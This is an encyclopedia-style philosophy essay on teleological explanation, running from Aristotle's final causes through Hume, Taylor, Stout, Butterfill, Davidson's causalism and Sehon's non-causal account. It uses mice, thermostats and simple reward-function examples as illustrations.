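# Teleological explanation of goal-directed behaviour in agents and artificial systems

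## What a teleological explanation is

A teleological explanation accounts for something by citing the end it serves. For example, a knife is sharp so that it will cut, bees huddle together to keep warm, and a woman runs to catch a bus. The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined "teleology" in 1728 from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or goal, but people had explained things this way since long before then. Biologists, psychologists and engineers rely on such explanations as much as everyone else does, and philosophers have argued since antiquity over when they are legitimate and what could make them true.

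A teleological explanation usually has the form "S does B in order to bring about G", where S is a system, B is something it does and G is the end. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), groups "in order to" with "for the sake of" and "for the purpose of" because each expresses a relation of means to end. Without that relation, the sentence would not explain why S does B, as the biologist Ernst Mayr showed in 1974 with two sentences about the wood thrush. Saying that the thrush migrates in autumn *in order to* escape the northern winter gives a possible reason for the journey, while saying that it migrates *and thereby* escapes the winter gives only the journey and its result.

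A teleological explanation differs from an explanation by prior causes. When a mouse turns left at a junction in a maze, one could explain the turn by the muscles that contracted, the nerves that fired and the odour molecules that reached its nose, or one could say that it turned left to get to the cheese. Both explanations may be true, but they group cases differently. If the maze is flooded, a mouse that swims left has a quite different muscular history from one that walks left, but the teleological explanation is the same. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought the two kinds of explanation ultimately differ only in whether they emphasise where a process leads or the conditions that started it. Tugby thinks the difference goes deeper. Either way, a full causal history does not by itself rule out the teleological explanation. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's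 false dilemma*, trace much of scientists' dislike of teleology to ancient debates that set deterministic theories against teleological ones, and argue that their own account is consistent with physical determinism.

Some systems fit the form easily and others strain it. These five cover most of the range:

- A pendulum. A gust of wind disturbs it, it swings in smaller and smaller arcs, and it comes to rest hanging straight down.
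- A thermostat set to 20 °C. It switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warmer.
- A woodpecker hunting grubs. It taps along a dead trunk, drills, and flies to another tree if it finds nothing.
- A mouse in a maze, with a piece of cheese somewhere inside.
- A chess program. It searches several moves ahead and plays the move with the best score, even if that costs it the queen.

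Nearly everyone would accept that a woodpecker drills in order to reach grubs, but hardly anyone would say that a pendulum swings in order to hang straight. Thermostats and chess programs are harder to classify, and philosophers have put much of their work into explaining why.

### Aristotle's four causes

The classic treatment is Aristotle's, in *Physics, Book II*. He observes that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he distinguishes four kinds of answer to that question. His word for all four is usually translated as "cause", which misleads modern readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests thinking of an Aristotelian cause as a type of explanation.

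In Aristotle's account, a bronze statue has four causes. The material cause is the bronze, and the formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue. The efficient cause, the source of the change, is the art of bronze-casting, which Aristotle considers a more precise answer than the individual sculptor. The final cause is the finished statue, since the caster makes the mould and melts the metal for the sake of it. Final causes also explain human action. When asked why a man is walking about, we answer "to be healthy" and think we have given the cause. Drugs and surgical instruments are also for the sake of health, as means to it.

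Aristotle explains a statue by citing the sculptor's art rather than the sculptor. This explanation describes what it takes to turn a lump of bronze into a statue, without referring to what the sculptor believes or wants. Aristotle can therefore explain plants and spiders in the same way without attributing thoughts to them. He calls it absurd to deny purpose merely because we do not see an agent deliberating, and adds that art does not deliberate either.

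In chapter 8 Aristotle presents the case against final causes in nature. Rain falls because vapour rises, cools and turns to water. The rain makes corn grow and can also rot grain on a threshing floor, but it does not fall for the sake of either. The same may be true of teeth. On this view, front teeth come up sharp and back teeth broad by material necessity, and the arrangement happens to suit eating. Animals with badly arranged parts died out, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles said of his man-faced oxen.

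Aristotle replies that teeth always, or nearly always, come up in this way, and that coincidences do not happen so regularly. Frequent rain, for example, would be a coincidence in summer but not in winter. If such things must be either coincidental or for an end, then teeth, which are not coincidental, are for an end.

This argument fails as a proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not read it as one. On its reading, Aristotle offers final causes as the best explanation of the regular match between an animal's teeth and its needs, which his opponent leaves unexplained. The argument has to rest on this match, because regularity alone would imply that winter rain has an end too. The weak premise is that the match must be due either to coincidence or to an end. Natural selection acting on inherited variation produces regular, useful parts without anything in the process aiming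 at them. Empedocles held that well-fitted animals survived, but he did not explain why their offspring should resemble them. Aristotle objects that, on this account, anything might have grown from a given seed. He was right that the regularity needed explaining, though there turned out to be a kind of explanation he had not considered.

Aristotle's account of necessity in the same book has lasted better. He says that a saw has to be made of iron *if* there is to be sawing, and he calls this necessity "on a hypothesis". The reasoning starts from the end, sawing, and works back to what it requires, whereas an explanation by prior causes starts from the materials and works forward.

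### What physics dropped and biology kept

Early modern natural philosophers mostly gave up on final causes. Francis Bacon complained that searching for them had hindered the discovery of physical causes, and René Descartes held that they were useless in physics because a finite mind cannot know God's purposes. Textbooks overstate this break. Robert Boyle thought mechanical and teleological explanations of living things were compatible, and Immanuel Kant held that human beings cannot help understanding organisms as if they were purposive, although the purpose is only apparent.

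Charles Darwin then removed the strongest reason for invoking a designer. According to Ayala, natural selection made it possible to explain by natural causes how organisms are adapted to their surroundings. But Darwin still asked what things were for. *Darwin was a Teleologist* documents that he called the answer to "What is S for?" the "Final Cause" of S, and denied that S had one when he thought it was not for anything.

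Biologists kept teleological language because it remained useful. In the 1960s they asked what the thymus was for, and the answer became part of the foundation of modern immunology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) reports that most people think such notions cannot be eliminated from medicine, genetics and the study of animal behaviour. Psychologists had an even plainer reason to keep them, because people and at least some animals seem to act on representations of their goals. An account of behaviour that left out these representations would omit much of what psychologists want to explain.

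Many biologists were nevertheless so embarrassed to speak of ends that they wrote that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, rather than that it came ashore *to* lay them. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", to make clear that recognising an end does not imply that the end caused anything. According to Hennig's *Teleonomy*, he did so because he took Aristotelian final causes to be causes in the pushing and pulling sense. On that assumption, a process with a final cause either has its own outcome among its causes or involves a mind that represents the outcome, and biology cannot accept either as a general principle. The new word let biologists describe a turtle's behaviour by its end without yet explaining it.

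This is unfair to Aristotle, who kept final and efficient causes apart, as Hennig points out. Hennig also finds that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used "teleonomic" in a very similar way in 1937, to describe what a person habitually tries to do without positing hidden traits as the causes. The word's meaning also changed. George Williams used it for the study of adaptation, and Mayr restricted it to processes that run on a program, which brings a particular causal explanation back into the definition. It is still useful to distinguish describing the end of a behaviour from explaining its cause. For example, someone had to notice that turtles come ashore to lay eggs before anyone could ask what makes them do so.

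### Must the future cause the present?

This caution comes from a fear that teleological explanations require the future to influence the past. Garson gives the example of a kidney, which has to be in the body before it can filter blood. How, then, can its filtering explain why it is there? The same puzzle arises for behaviour. If a mouse turns left at noon and eats at one minute past, the eating seems to explain the turning.

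The later outcome cannot cause the behaviour, because the explanation holds even when the behaviour fails. Suppose someone took the cheese away an hour ago. The mouse still turns left in order to get to it, and the explanation is as good as it was before, but there is no later meal that could have caused the turn. Tugby makes the same reply about artefacts, that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. Whatever makes the explanation true must therefore be present when the behaviour happens or earlier.

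The main accounts all meet this condition, in different ways. *Goal attributions in biology* describes a usage in work on animals in which goal-directed behaviour results from a mental representation of a goal state. In that usage, the cause is a state the mouse is in now. If goal-directed behaviour is control by feedback, the cause is the present gap between the room's temperature and the thermostat's setting. On theories that ground functions in selection, the cause is in the past, so this woodpecker has a chisel-like beak because such beaks helped its ancestors get food. On organisational theories, a heart still exists partly because its earlier beats supplied it with oxygen. Accounts that analyse a part's causal role cite what the part can do for the larger system now. McShea and colleagues cite a larger structure surrounding the system, such as the gradient of gene expression that directs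 cells in an embryo. Tugby appeals to powers, which he takes to be real present properties that are directed at outcomes whether or not the outcomes occur.

These accounts disagree about a great deal, and several of them have difficulty with cases of failure, since it is not obvious what determines the goal of behaviour that never reaches one. That difficulty concerns the present and the past, and does not involve backward causation.

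### End-state, goal, function and purpose

Everyday speech uses several terms interchangeably here, including *end-state* and *goal*. An *end-state* is a condition that a system tends to reach or keep, whatever the reason, such as hanging straight down for a pendulum. A *goal* is an end-state or preference that explains the system's behaviour and by which that behaviour can succeed or fail. A woodpecker that drills all morning and finds no grubs has failed at something, but it is much less clear that a pendulum caught in mid-swing has failed at anything.

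A result can be welcome without having been a goal. Aristotle imagines a man collecting money for a feast who goes somewhere on other business and happens to meet someone who pays him. He would have gone there for the money had he known he could get it, but he didn't know, so getting paid was luck.

A *function* is what a part or an artefact is for. The function of a thermostat's bimetallic strip is to gauge temperature. A coat peg's function is to hold coats, though the peg is too simple to have a goal. Functions may still depend on goals, since Tugby argues that a thing has a function when it contributes to some system's goal. *Purpose* is the loosest of these words, and it is clearest when kept for goals that an agent has in mind. A biologist who says that bees huddle to keep warm need not mean that the bees have that goal in mind.

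Ends also differ in where they come from. *Intrinsic* ends belong to a system by its own nature or organisation, and *extrinsic* ends come from its makers or users. Plato's teleology was extrinsic, with a divine craftsman modelling the world on an eternal good. Aristotle held that living things have their ends within themselves. He borrowed an illustration from the sophist Antiphon: if a wooden bed were planted and something sprouted, it would be wood and not a bed, because the wood is a bed only through the carpenter's work.

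Machines are hard to classify because they can involve both the ends people have for them and the ends their own behaviour is directed towards. The engineer who built a thermostat and the householder who uses it both want a warm room, but the device also adjusts its output to the temperature whatever anybody wants. The two kinds of end can differ, as the mathematicians and engineers who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, noticed. For example, a weapon may reliably pursue targets that its designers never intended.

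### Policy, utility function and reward function

Formal work on goals uses three more terms, and the mouse can serve for all of them.

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for what a system does given what it has observed. It describes the system's behaviour but not what the behaviour is for. It is written π(a | h), the probability of action a after the history of observations h. If the mouse turns left nine times in ten when it smells cheese on the left, then π(left | smell on the left) = 0.9.

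A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those an agent prefers. Suppose cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, an empty corner 0 and an electric shock −2. The left arm leads to cheese with probability 0.8 and to a shock with probability 0.2; the right arm leads to cheese with probability 0.3 and otherwise to an empty corner. The expected utility of going left is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, and that of going right is 0.3, so a mouse that maximises expected utility goes left. If the shock were worth −3 instead, the expected utility of going left would fall to 0.2, and the same mouse would go right.

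A *reward function* generates the numerical signal used to train a reinforcement learner, a system that adjusts its policy by trial and error to accumulate more of that signal. An experimenter might build a simulated mouse and give it 10 points for reaching the cheese and −1 for every step. A four-step route then earns 6 points and a nine-step route earns 1, so training tends to favour policies that take the shorter route.

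We cannot infer a learner's goal from its reward function alone. Suppose mice are rewarded for reaching cheese that is always in the north-east corner during training. A mouse that follows the smell of cheese and a mouse that heads for the north-east corner would earn the same reward. If the cheese is then moved to the south-west, the first mouse walks to the cheese and the second walks to an empty corner, although the same reward function trained them both.

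## Explanation by what is and explanation by what ought to be

When a mouse turns left to get to the cheese, it does what it ought to do, given where the cheese is. Philosophers disagree about whether that "ought" helps to explain the turn. On one view, the mouse turns left because of the state of its nose and nerves, and the turn happens to be the correct one. On the other, it turns left *because* that is the correct way to go, and would have turned right if the cheese had been on the right.

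### Hume's question

The question of whether to explain behaviour by what is or by what ought to be differs from Hume's famous question about "is" and "ought". In the last paragraph of Book III, Part I, Section I of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complains that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly use "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. He thinks they should give a reason for "what seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others".

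According to Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, philosophers link the principle "no ought from an is" with Hume so firmly that they call it "Hume's Law", although they disagree about how to read the passage behind it. The slogan does not appear in that passage. Hume qualified his claim with "seems" and asked for an explanation that other writers had failed to give.

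Hume's Law says that facts about what is the case cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Someone who accepts it can still hold that the fact that something ought to happen can explain why it happens. A surgeon might agree that no list of facts about a patient entails that she ought to operate, and still say that she operated because the patient ought to have the operation. Hume's Law makes it more ambitious to explain events by oughts, because nobody could then restate the explanations in terms of plain facts, such as how a learner represents its situation as opposed to what earns it reward.

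Earlier in the same section (available in modern spelling as Standard Ebooks' *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*), Hume argues that morality cannot be a conclusion of reason, because morality affects what people do and reason alone, which is "perfectly inert", never does. Reason can influence conduct only when someone uses it to discover that a thing they would want exists, or to find the means to get it. Knowing what virtue requires is therefore different from being moved to do it. Anyone who explains behaviour by what ought to happen has to explain how the ought influences what the agent does.

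### Instrumental, functional and moral oughts

"Ought" has at least three uses that matter for explanation. An *instrumental ought* concerns what someone should do to achieve an end, whether or not that end is morally good. A *functional ought* concerns what a part or an artefact is supposed to do. A *moral ought* concerns right conduct, regardless of what the agent wants.

A diver goes after a ring on the seabed. Given her goal, she ought to hold her breath. As carbon dioxide builds up in her blood, her breathing reflex ought to make her gasp, because that is what the reflex is for. If the ring belongs to someone else, she ought to give it back, whether she wants to or not.

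Hume gives an example of someone who violates an instrumental ought but not a moral one. A man sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly takes it to be delicious, and chooses the wrong means of reaching it. He has made two errors, but nobody would call him wicked for either. Conversely, a poisoner who picks an odourless poison has done what he should, given his end, and we can explain his choice that way even though he should not be poisoning anyone.

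Functional oughts are different again, because they apply to things that have no ends in view. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that something is a heart because of what its evolutionary history makes it supposed to do, so a malformed heart that cannot do it is still a heart. She extends the idea to beliefs and intentions. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, objects to this extension because evolution favours means to one overall end, propagation, while people have ends of their own. If the diver wants the ring for its beauty, the fact that some behaviour would help her leave descendants does not show that she should do it to get the ring.

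### Taylor's law and Noble's objection

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made the instrumental ought part of a scientific law. He proposed that we explain an event teleologically when we bring it under a law that makes whether it occurs depend on whether it is required for some end. For the mouse, the law might be that it makes whatever movement is required to reach the cheese. This law covers both walking and swimming, which have in common only that each was required at the time.

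Such a law refers to a fact about the present. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who built his own theory of goals on Taylor's, calls this kind of fact an "instrumental property" of an organism. Roughly, an animal has one when it is in a position where a particular movement would bring about a particular result. The mouse has this property before it moves, because the property depends only on where the mouse and the cheese are and how the maze is built.

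Taylor thought it was an empirical question whether teleological laws govern human and animal behaviour or whether mechanical laws can replace them. If an engineer built a mechanical dog to chase rabbits and could explain all its movements without the concept of purpose, then in Taylor's view the dog's behaviour would not really be purposive. The same would be true of human behaviour if scientists could explain human movements this way.

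The physiologist Denis Noble published an objection in 1967. As Noble (2022) recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Taylor's defence seemed to require that an animal's behaviour could differ without any corresponding difference at a lower level, such as in its nerves. As a physiologist, he found this difficult to accept. If the mouse turns left today and right tomorrow because someone has moved the cheese, something inside the mouse must differ between the two days, or it would turn the same way both times. But if there is always such a difference, a law that cites only the mouse's present internal state should predict every turn that Taylor's law predicts.

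Taylor replied that he did not need a gap. Even if every behavioural state has a corresponding neural state, the behavioural states might form a pattern that explains what the animal does, while the neural states look like a disordered list. For example, the nerve signals for walking left, swimming left and climbing over a block may have nothing interesting in common, although each movement takes the mouse towards the cheese. Noble answered that this made the validity of teleological explanation a conceptual issue and no longer an empirical one.

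Noble's answer seems mostly right. If a teleological explanation can stand even when every behavioural state has a corresponding neural state, then discovering those neural states cannot refute it. Taylor can no longer use the same discovery to show that the mechanical dog has no purposes, since the dog's circuits may also look disordered compared with the simple pattern of chasing rabbits. Part of the issue is still empirical, because physiologists can find out whether the neural states have an explanatory pattern of their own. But they cannot determine by experiment whether a pattern in behaviour explains anything when a complete list of causes exists at the level below.

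Noble has since come to think that it does. He cites the giant nerve fibre that the zoologist J. Z. Young discovered in squid. The fibre triggers the jet of water that carries the squid away from predators. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it to build their mathematical model of the nerve impulse, which implies that thick fibres conduct faster than thin ones. Young thought their analysis was too low-level to explain the squid's goal-directed escape. When they won the Nobel Prize, he remarked that it was a bit like giving a prize to the typewriter instead of the author. However, Noble's example mainly concerns function, because it explains why squid have a thick fibre. Taylor wanted to explain why an animal makes a particular movement at a particular time.

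### Stout's theory

Stout thinks that Taylor's law is too weak, even if it survives Noble's objection. He makes the same complaint about Larry Wright's 1976 adaptation, in which S does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because it tends to bring about G. Suppose the water in a U-shaped tube stands higher in one arm than in the other. The higher level drops, and on Wright's definition it does so for the sake of making the levels equal, which hardly anyone would accept as a purpose.

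In Stout's other counterexample, a pile of dirty dishes is a health hazard, which gives the owner a good reason to wash them. The hazard so upsets somebody else that they threaten to kill the owner unless he washes the dishes, and he does so to save his life. The hazard both justifies and causes the washing, but he does not wash the dishes in order to avoid the hazard. So a good reason has to cause an action in the right way, not just cause it.

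Stout's own theory starts from a man called Boris, who returned a jacket because he could not afford it. This explanation cites a fact about Boris's money and leaves his mind out of it. Many philosophers would say that the real explanation is that Boris *thought* he could not afford the jacket, and that the state of his finances matters only because it led him to think so. Stout calls this move the "internalist shift", and he quotes Donald Davidson, who held that the primary reason for an action is a belief and a favourable attitude that together cause it. Stout accepts that beliefs and desires can cause actions. He denies that they come first in the explanation, and argues for a different order:

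1. A teleological explanation explains something by what justifies it. Boris's lack of money is a reason why he should return the jacket as well as a reason why he did.
2. What justifies an action is a matter of the facts. If Boris merely thought he was short of money, that might excuse him for returning the jacket, but it would not make returning it the right thing to do.
3. Teleological explanations are causal. Someone who asks why Boris went back to the shop wants to know what made it happen, and the answer about his money tells them.
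4. A causal explanation shows how some process produced the result. It does so by means of a theory of how the process works, from which a description of the result follows.
5. For an action, the theory is one of practical rationality. The process adapts its results to whatever is objectively rational to do.

It follows that Boris returned the jacket because he should have. In Stout's own terms, value has a causal role in nature.

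The claim that the process *adapts* distinguishes Boris from the water in the tube. If the shop had refused to take the jacket back, he might have sold it to a friend, and if he had come into money, he would have kept it. The water would level out in the same way even if that flooded the laboratory. The dishwasher's behaviour does adapt to a reason, but to the wrong one, the threat rather than the germs. He would still have washed the dishes if the germs had gone and the threat had remained.

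It is not entirely clear which kind of ought Stout needs. A burglar wears gloves because he should, given that he wants to leave no fingerprints, so the justification need not be moral. But Stout also says that an action's being required for an end justifies it only if the end is itself justified, which is why he thinks Taylor's law leaves something out. If he means this strictly, he has to say what justifies the burglar's end. If he means only that the burglar must really have the end, then the theory uses an ordinary instrumental ought, and the claim that "value has a causal role" is less startling than it sounds.

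Stout must also answer Hume, who thought that reason cannot move anyone to act without passion. Stout agrees that nobody acts without a desire, but replies, following Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, that the desire need not be an extra part of the reason. When we take someone to act for a certain reason, we thereby ascribe a desire to them. Unlike McDowell, Stout extends this reply to beliefs.

Bernard Williams raised a related objection. There might be a reason for Owen to join the army even if he has no motivation to, so this reason could not by itself explain his joining. Stout answers that the same fact can explain someone's action in one situation but not in another. That is true, but an opponent will want to know what makes the difference, and the obvious answer is something in Owen's mind. Stout can accept this, because he does not think an explanation has to list everything the result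 required.

### When the belief is false

The hardest case for Stout is an agent who makes a mistake. Suppose Boris misreads his bank statement and returns the jacket, which he can easily afford. We cannot say that he returned it because he could not afford it or because he should have returned it, since neither is true.

Stout sets out the argument that philosophers usually base on such cases. When Boris is mistaken, his belief explains what he does, and it would explain it just as well if it were true. So in both cases his belief is the most basic explanation, and facts about his money are never part of it.

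Stout accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. One way to reach that conclusion is to assume that if one explanation of an action is complete, nothing it leaves out can be essential to another equally basic explanation. On this assumption explanations are nested, and the belief remains at the centre when the facts are taken away. Stout thinks that explanations by beliefs and explanations by facts belong to different categories and do not form a single series. This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since a complete account of the mouse's muscles leaves out the cheese, yet few people would conclude that the cheese has no place in any basic explanation of why the mouse turned.

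Stout still needs to explain what Boris did when he wrongly believed he could not afford the jacket. He answers that other facts explain it, by a method of justification that works *as if* Boris could not afford the jacket. Boris takes the receipt from the drawer where it actually is, goes to the shop that sold him the jacket, and arrives before it closes. If the shop had moved, he would have gone to the new address. He should do all this if he is short of money, and Stout holds that believing he is short of money consists in his behaviour being governed in this way.

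This answer is ingenious, but it weakens the original claim that Boris acts because he should. The claim is now that he acts as he does because he should *if* a certain falsehood were true. Critics may say that this "assumption" is only a belief under another name. Stout can reply that we discover it by observing how Boris's behaviour varies with the facts, without first examining his mind. This reply works well for someone with one false belief and many true ones, but it is harder to apply to someone who is wrong about nearly everything, as in a vivid hallucination, because their behaviour has few facts to adapt to.

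Stout also argues that the internalist view has an unacceptable consequence. He claims that if only internal states such as beliefs justify what people do, then those states justify only an internal effort, and an action is nothing more than that effort. A woman whose arm did not move could then perform exactly the same action as when she raises it. Internalists may not have to accept the first step. If Boris's belief that he is short of money justifies anything, it seems to justify returning the jacket, not merely trying to return it.

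### Butterfill's two kinds of purposive action

Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that Stout and Davidson each describe a different kind of action, although they are usually taken to be giving rival accounts of the same thing. He calls philosophers such as Stout and Millikan "Teleologists" and those such as Davidson "Mentalists".

Suppose that Ashwin buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. This might be a good idea because she likes lilies, or because she likes being given flowers of any sort. Mentalists think that which of these is Ashwin's reason depends on the content of the state of mind he acts on. Teleologists think it depends on how his action works, so her liking lilies is his reason if the action normally achieves its purpose only when she likes them. Teleologists agree that Ashwin has beliefs and that these help to cause what he does. The two sides could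 name the same reason in every case and still disagree about whether he has that reason because of what he believes, or has the belief because of the reason he acts on.

In Butterfill's view, the Teleologist's account suits actions that are "information-based but unreflective", which happen because they are in fact reasonable. People who run after a departing bus often could not say whether they hope to reach the door in time or to make the driver see them and wait. They run for a purpose, and there may be a particular reason why running makes sense, but they are not thinking about it. The Mentalist's account suits actions "done for reasons", which happen partly because the agent is aware of the reasons *as* reasons.

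Acting on a belief is not enough to put an action into the Mentalist's category. In Butterfill's example, Richard wants a subordinate to think well of him and shows her favouritism because he believes she is wealthy. He also thinks that wealthy people are unimpressed by favouritism, but he cannot help himself. His belief about her wealth causes his behaviour without being his reason for it, much as the health hazard caused the washing-up without being the dishwasher's reason. The belief would supply his reason only if he saw how it counted in favour of what he was doing.

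To show that some purposive action involves no such awareness, Butterfill describes an experiment by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then made it ill, which gave it an aversion to the solution, and gave it no more until it had recovered. When they let it return to the lever, it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar. It stopped only after it had received some solution and shown its aversion. Butterfill argues that a learned association between the lever and the sugar cannot explain this, since the rat was already averse to the sugar when it began pressing again. He concludes that the rat pressed the lever to get something it did not yet know it disliked.

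The experiment, as Butterfill describes it, does not establish this. A rat that pressed merely out of habit, built up by past rewards and involving no representation of the sugar, would also press at first and might stop when the result was unpleasant. Butterfill says he has left out the experiment's controls, which would have to exclude this possibility. He also has a second argument that does not depend on the rat. On a standard test, behaviour is purposive if an agent with a goal normally does whatever is most appropriate for achieving it. An animal could pass this test without ever thinking about its reasons.

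Butterfill argues against the Teleologist with the example of Tom, who recklessly overtakes another car to impress his passenger, Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving will not impress her. If Tom wrongly believed that it would, he would be misguided but not irrational, and if he were in a frenzy, he would have no purpose at all. To call him irrational, we have to say both that he acted for a purpose and that he knew of a good reason why the action would not serve it. According to Butterfill, the Teleologist cannot say this, because on the Teleologist's account an agent's reasons are conditions under which the action normally succeeds, and so they always favour it. He adds that if the standards Tom accepts matter when he breaks them, there is no reason to think they stop mattering when he follows them.

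One could object that Tom is not trying to impress Ayesha and perhaps just enjoys feeling daring, or that for a moment he believes she will admire him after all. That may be true of some reckless drivers, but it is implausible that nobody ever pursues an end by means they know to be useless. Stout might reply that Tom's knowledge shows elsewhere in his behaviour, for example in the advice he would give a friend. But the overtaking would still need an explanation, and the explanation cannot be that Tom's behaviour was adapting to what he had good reason to do, even assuming all his beliefs were true.

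## Whether reasons explain actions as causes

Suppose Tom overtook because he wanted to impress Ayesha. Davidson argued in 1963 that "because" has its usual meaning here, and that Tom's reason caused his action. Many philosophers at the time thought this impossible. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they were convinced that even when a man knelt because he had decided to propose, his decision did not cause him to kneel. Davidson persuaded most of them, and *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* (Kietzmann, 2022) describes "causalism", the view that reasons are causes, as still dominant. A minority hold that we explain an action by giving the goal the agent directed it at, and that this does not amount to giving its cause.

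### Davidson's challenge

Davidson's argument starts from the fact that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, discusses an example from Alfred Mele, one of the leading causalists. Al wants to mow his lawn this week, and this morning suits his schedule. He also wants to get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by starting her mower at dawn, and he thinks that mowing this morning would repay her. Al mows the lawn, and Mele stipulates that he does it for only one of these reasons.

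Al's wish for revenge and his wish to fit the job in both favour mowing, so we cannot tell which one he acted on just by listing his reasons. If he mowed for revenge, something must be true of his wish for revenge that is not true of his wish to fit the job in. Davidson proposed that the wish for revenge caused the mowing and the other wish did not. He argued that this was the best available explanation, and challenged anyone who rejected it to find a better one.

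Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, separates this into two challenges. The epistemic challenge is to explain how we find out which reason Al acted on, and the metaphysical challenge is to explain what makes it true that he acted on that reason. An account can meet the first without addressing the second, and much of the argument since 1963 has been about whether Davidson's opponents have answered only the epistemic one.

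### The case for causes

In Davidson's theory, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. For example, Al wants to do things that annoy his neighbour, and he believes that mowing now will annoy her. His desire and belief explain why mowing appealed to him, and they also cause him to mow.

The theory therefore keeps much of what Davidson's opponents cared about. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein held that when we give someone's reason, we redescribe what he did, as when we call an outstretched arm a signal. Davidson agreed, but replied that we often redescribe events by naming their causes. If we learn that an injured man was burned, we can redescribe his injury as a burn, and we also know its cause.

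Davidson thought that one event causes another however we describe them, and that strict causal laws use only physical terms. On this view, Al's wish for revenge can cause his mowing without a law that vengeful people mow lawns, if the wish and the mowing have physical descriptions that fall under a strict law. Nobody needs to know what those descriptions are.

Löhrer objects that this doesn't help with Al. Knowing only that some physical cause lies behind the mowing doesn't tell us whether that cause corresponds to revenge or to convenience, so the theory fails to answer the epistemic challenge. But a causalist can reply with an example from William Child, which Queloz quotes. Birdwatchers can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and length, without seeing the bird, even though the difference between the two songs is that different birds produce them. Similarly, we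 might work out Al's reason from his remarks and habits, even though what makes it his reason is its causal role. Queloz answers that the example shows only that the difference *could* be causal, whereas Davidson needed to show that it must be.

He finds a better argument in the background of Davidson's work and calls it the "Master Argument":

1. An explanation by reasons explains why something happened.
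2. Only a causal explanation can explain why something happened.
3. So explanations by reasons are causal explanations.

This argument is harder to resist. Al's mower started up at a particular moment this morning. If his wish for revenge explains that, it seems the explanation must include something about what led up to it. Someone who denies the first premise has to say what we learn from Al's reason, if not why he mowed. Someone who denies the second can offer explanations by reasons as the counterexample, but the causalist will then ask why Al mowed when he did, and that is hard to answer without mentioning anything that brought the mowing about.

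### Deviant causal chains

The best-known difficulty for causalism comes from one of Davidson's own examples. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen, and the other man falls.

The climber had a reason to let go, and the reason caused him to let go, but he did not let go *for* that reason, or even intentionally. In Brewer's version of the case, the climber's releasing her partner depends causally on her belief and desire, although they are not why she does it. Philosophers call such a route from reason to behaviour a "deviant causal chain". Stout's dishwasher is a similar case, because a health hazard moved the dishwasher only through somebody's threat, but the dishwasher, unlike the climber, did act.

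Causalists usually respond that the reason must cause the action "in the right way". Davidson accepted this, but wrote that he despaired of spelling out what the right way is. The philosopher G. F. Schueler objects to the phrase itself. As Löhrer develops the point, "right" is a normative word and has no place in a scientific causal explanation. One event either causes another or it doesn't. The climber's thought made him tremble, and the trembling loosened his grip. This is an ordinary causal sequence, and we call it deviant only because we compare it with how he would have let go if he had meant to. If so, the causalist is using the idea of acting for a reason to explain what acting for a reason is.

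Mele tries to improve on earlier attempts by imagining agents with a mechanism in the brain that checks where each command to the muscles comes from. The mechanism lets a command through if an intention prompts it directly, but blocks it if nervousness does. A climber with this mechanism would keep his grip. Löhrer replies that Mele now excludes too much, because people often act intentionally while nervous, and some competitors perform at their best only because intending to do so excites them.

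In most such cases the reply seems too quick. A candidate who writes her exam with a racing heart is still writing because she intends to, and her nerves merely accompany the writing. The competitor is a harder case for Mele, since her excitement contributes to what her muscles do. He could say that it strengthens commands that her intention has already produced, whereas the climber's nerves replace his intention. This raises the original question again, which is whether he can draw that line without first deciding which cases count as actions.

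The climber example refutes the claim that a reason's causing behaviour is sufficient for acting on that reason, but not the claim that it is necessary. Davidson could give up hope of an analysis and still insist that if Al's wish for revenge played no part in causing the mowing, Al did not mow for revenge.

### Ends without causes

Scott Sehon has worked out the fullest non-causal answer. *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (Sehon 2008) briefly states his view that we explain behaviour by citing the state of affairs towards which the agent was directing it. When we say "Al mowed the lawn in order to annoy his neighbour", we mean that Al was directing his mowing towards annoying his neighbour, and no statement about causes has the same meaning. The view handles the climber easily, because he was not directing the loosening of his hands at anything and there is therefore no end to cite.

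Sehon also describes how to discover the end. Löhrer sets out the method, which begins from the assumption that people are broadly rational. Given everything else we know about the agent, we look for a goal that satisfies two conditions:

- The behaviour is the best available means to it.
- It is the most valuable goal that the behaviour could serve.

Löhrer thinks that agents act to realise what seems best to them, and that we understand an action when we see what value the agent meant it to realise. Sehon's emphasis on rationality makes his view similar to that of Daniel Dennett, who recommends predicting some systems by treating them as rational agents.

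The search for a goal has limits, because we must not attribute one that makes the rest of a person's life unintelligible. In Löhrer's example, Sally presses a key on her laptop and deletes the philosophy paper she is about to submit. Pressing the key was an effective way to delete the file. But the paper mattered to her, she isn't impulsive, and she believed the key would save her work. If we said she meant to delete it, we would have to revise most of what we know about her, so it is simpler to say she made a mistake.

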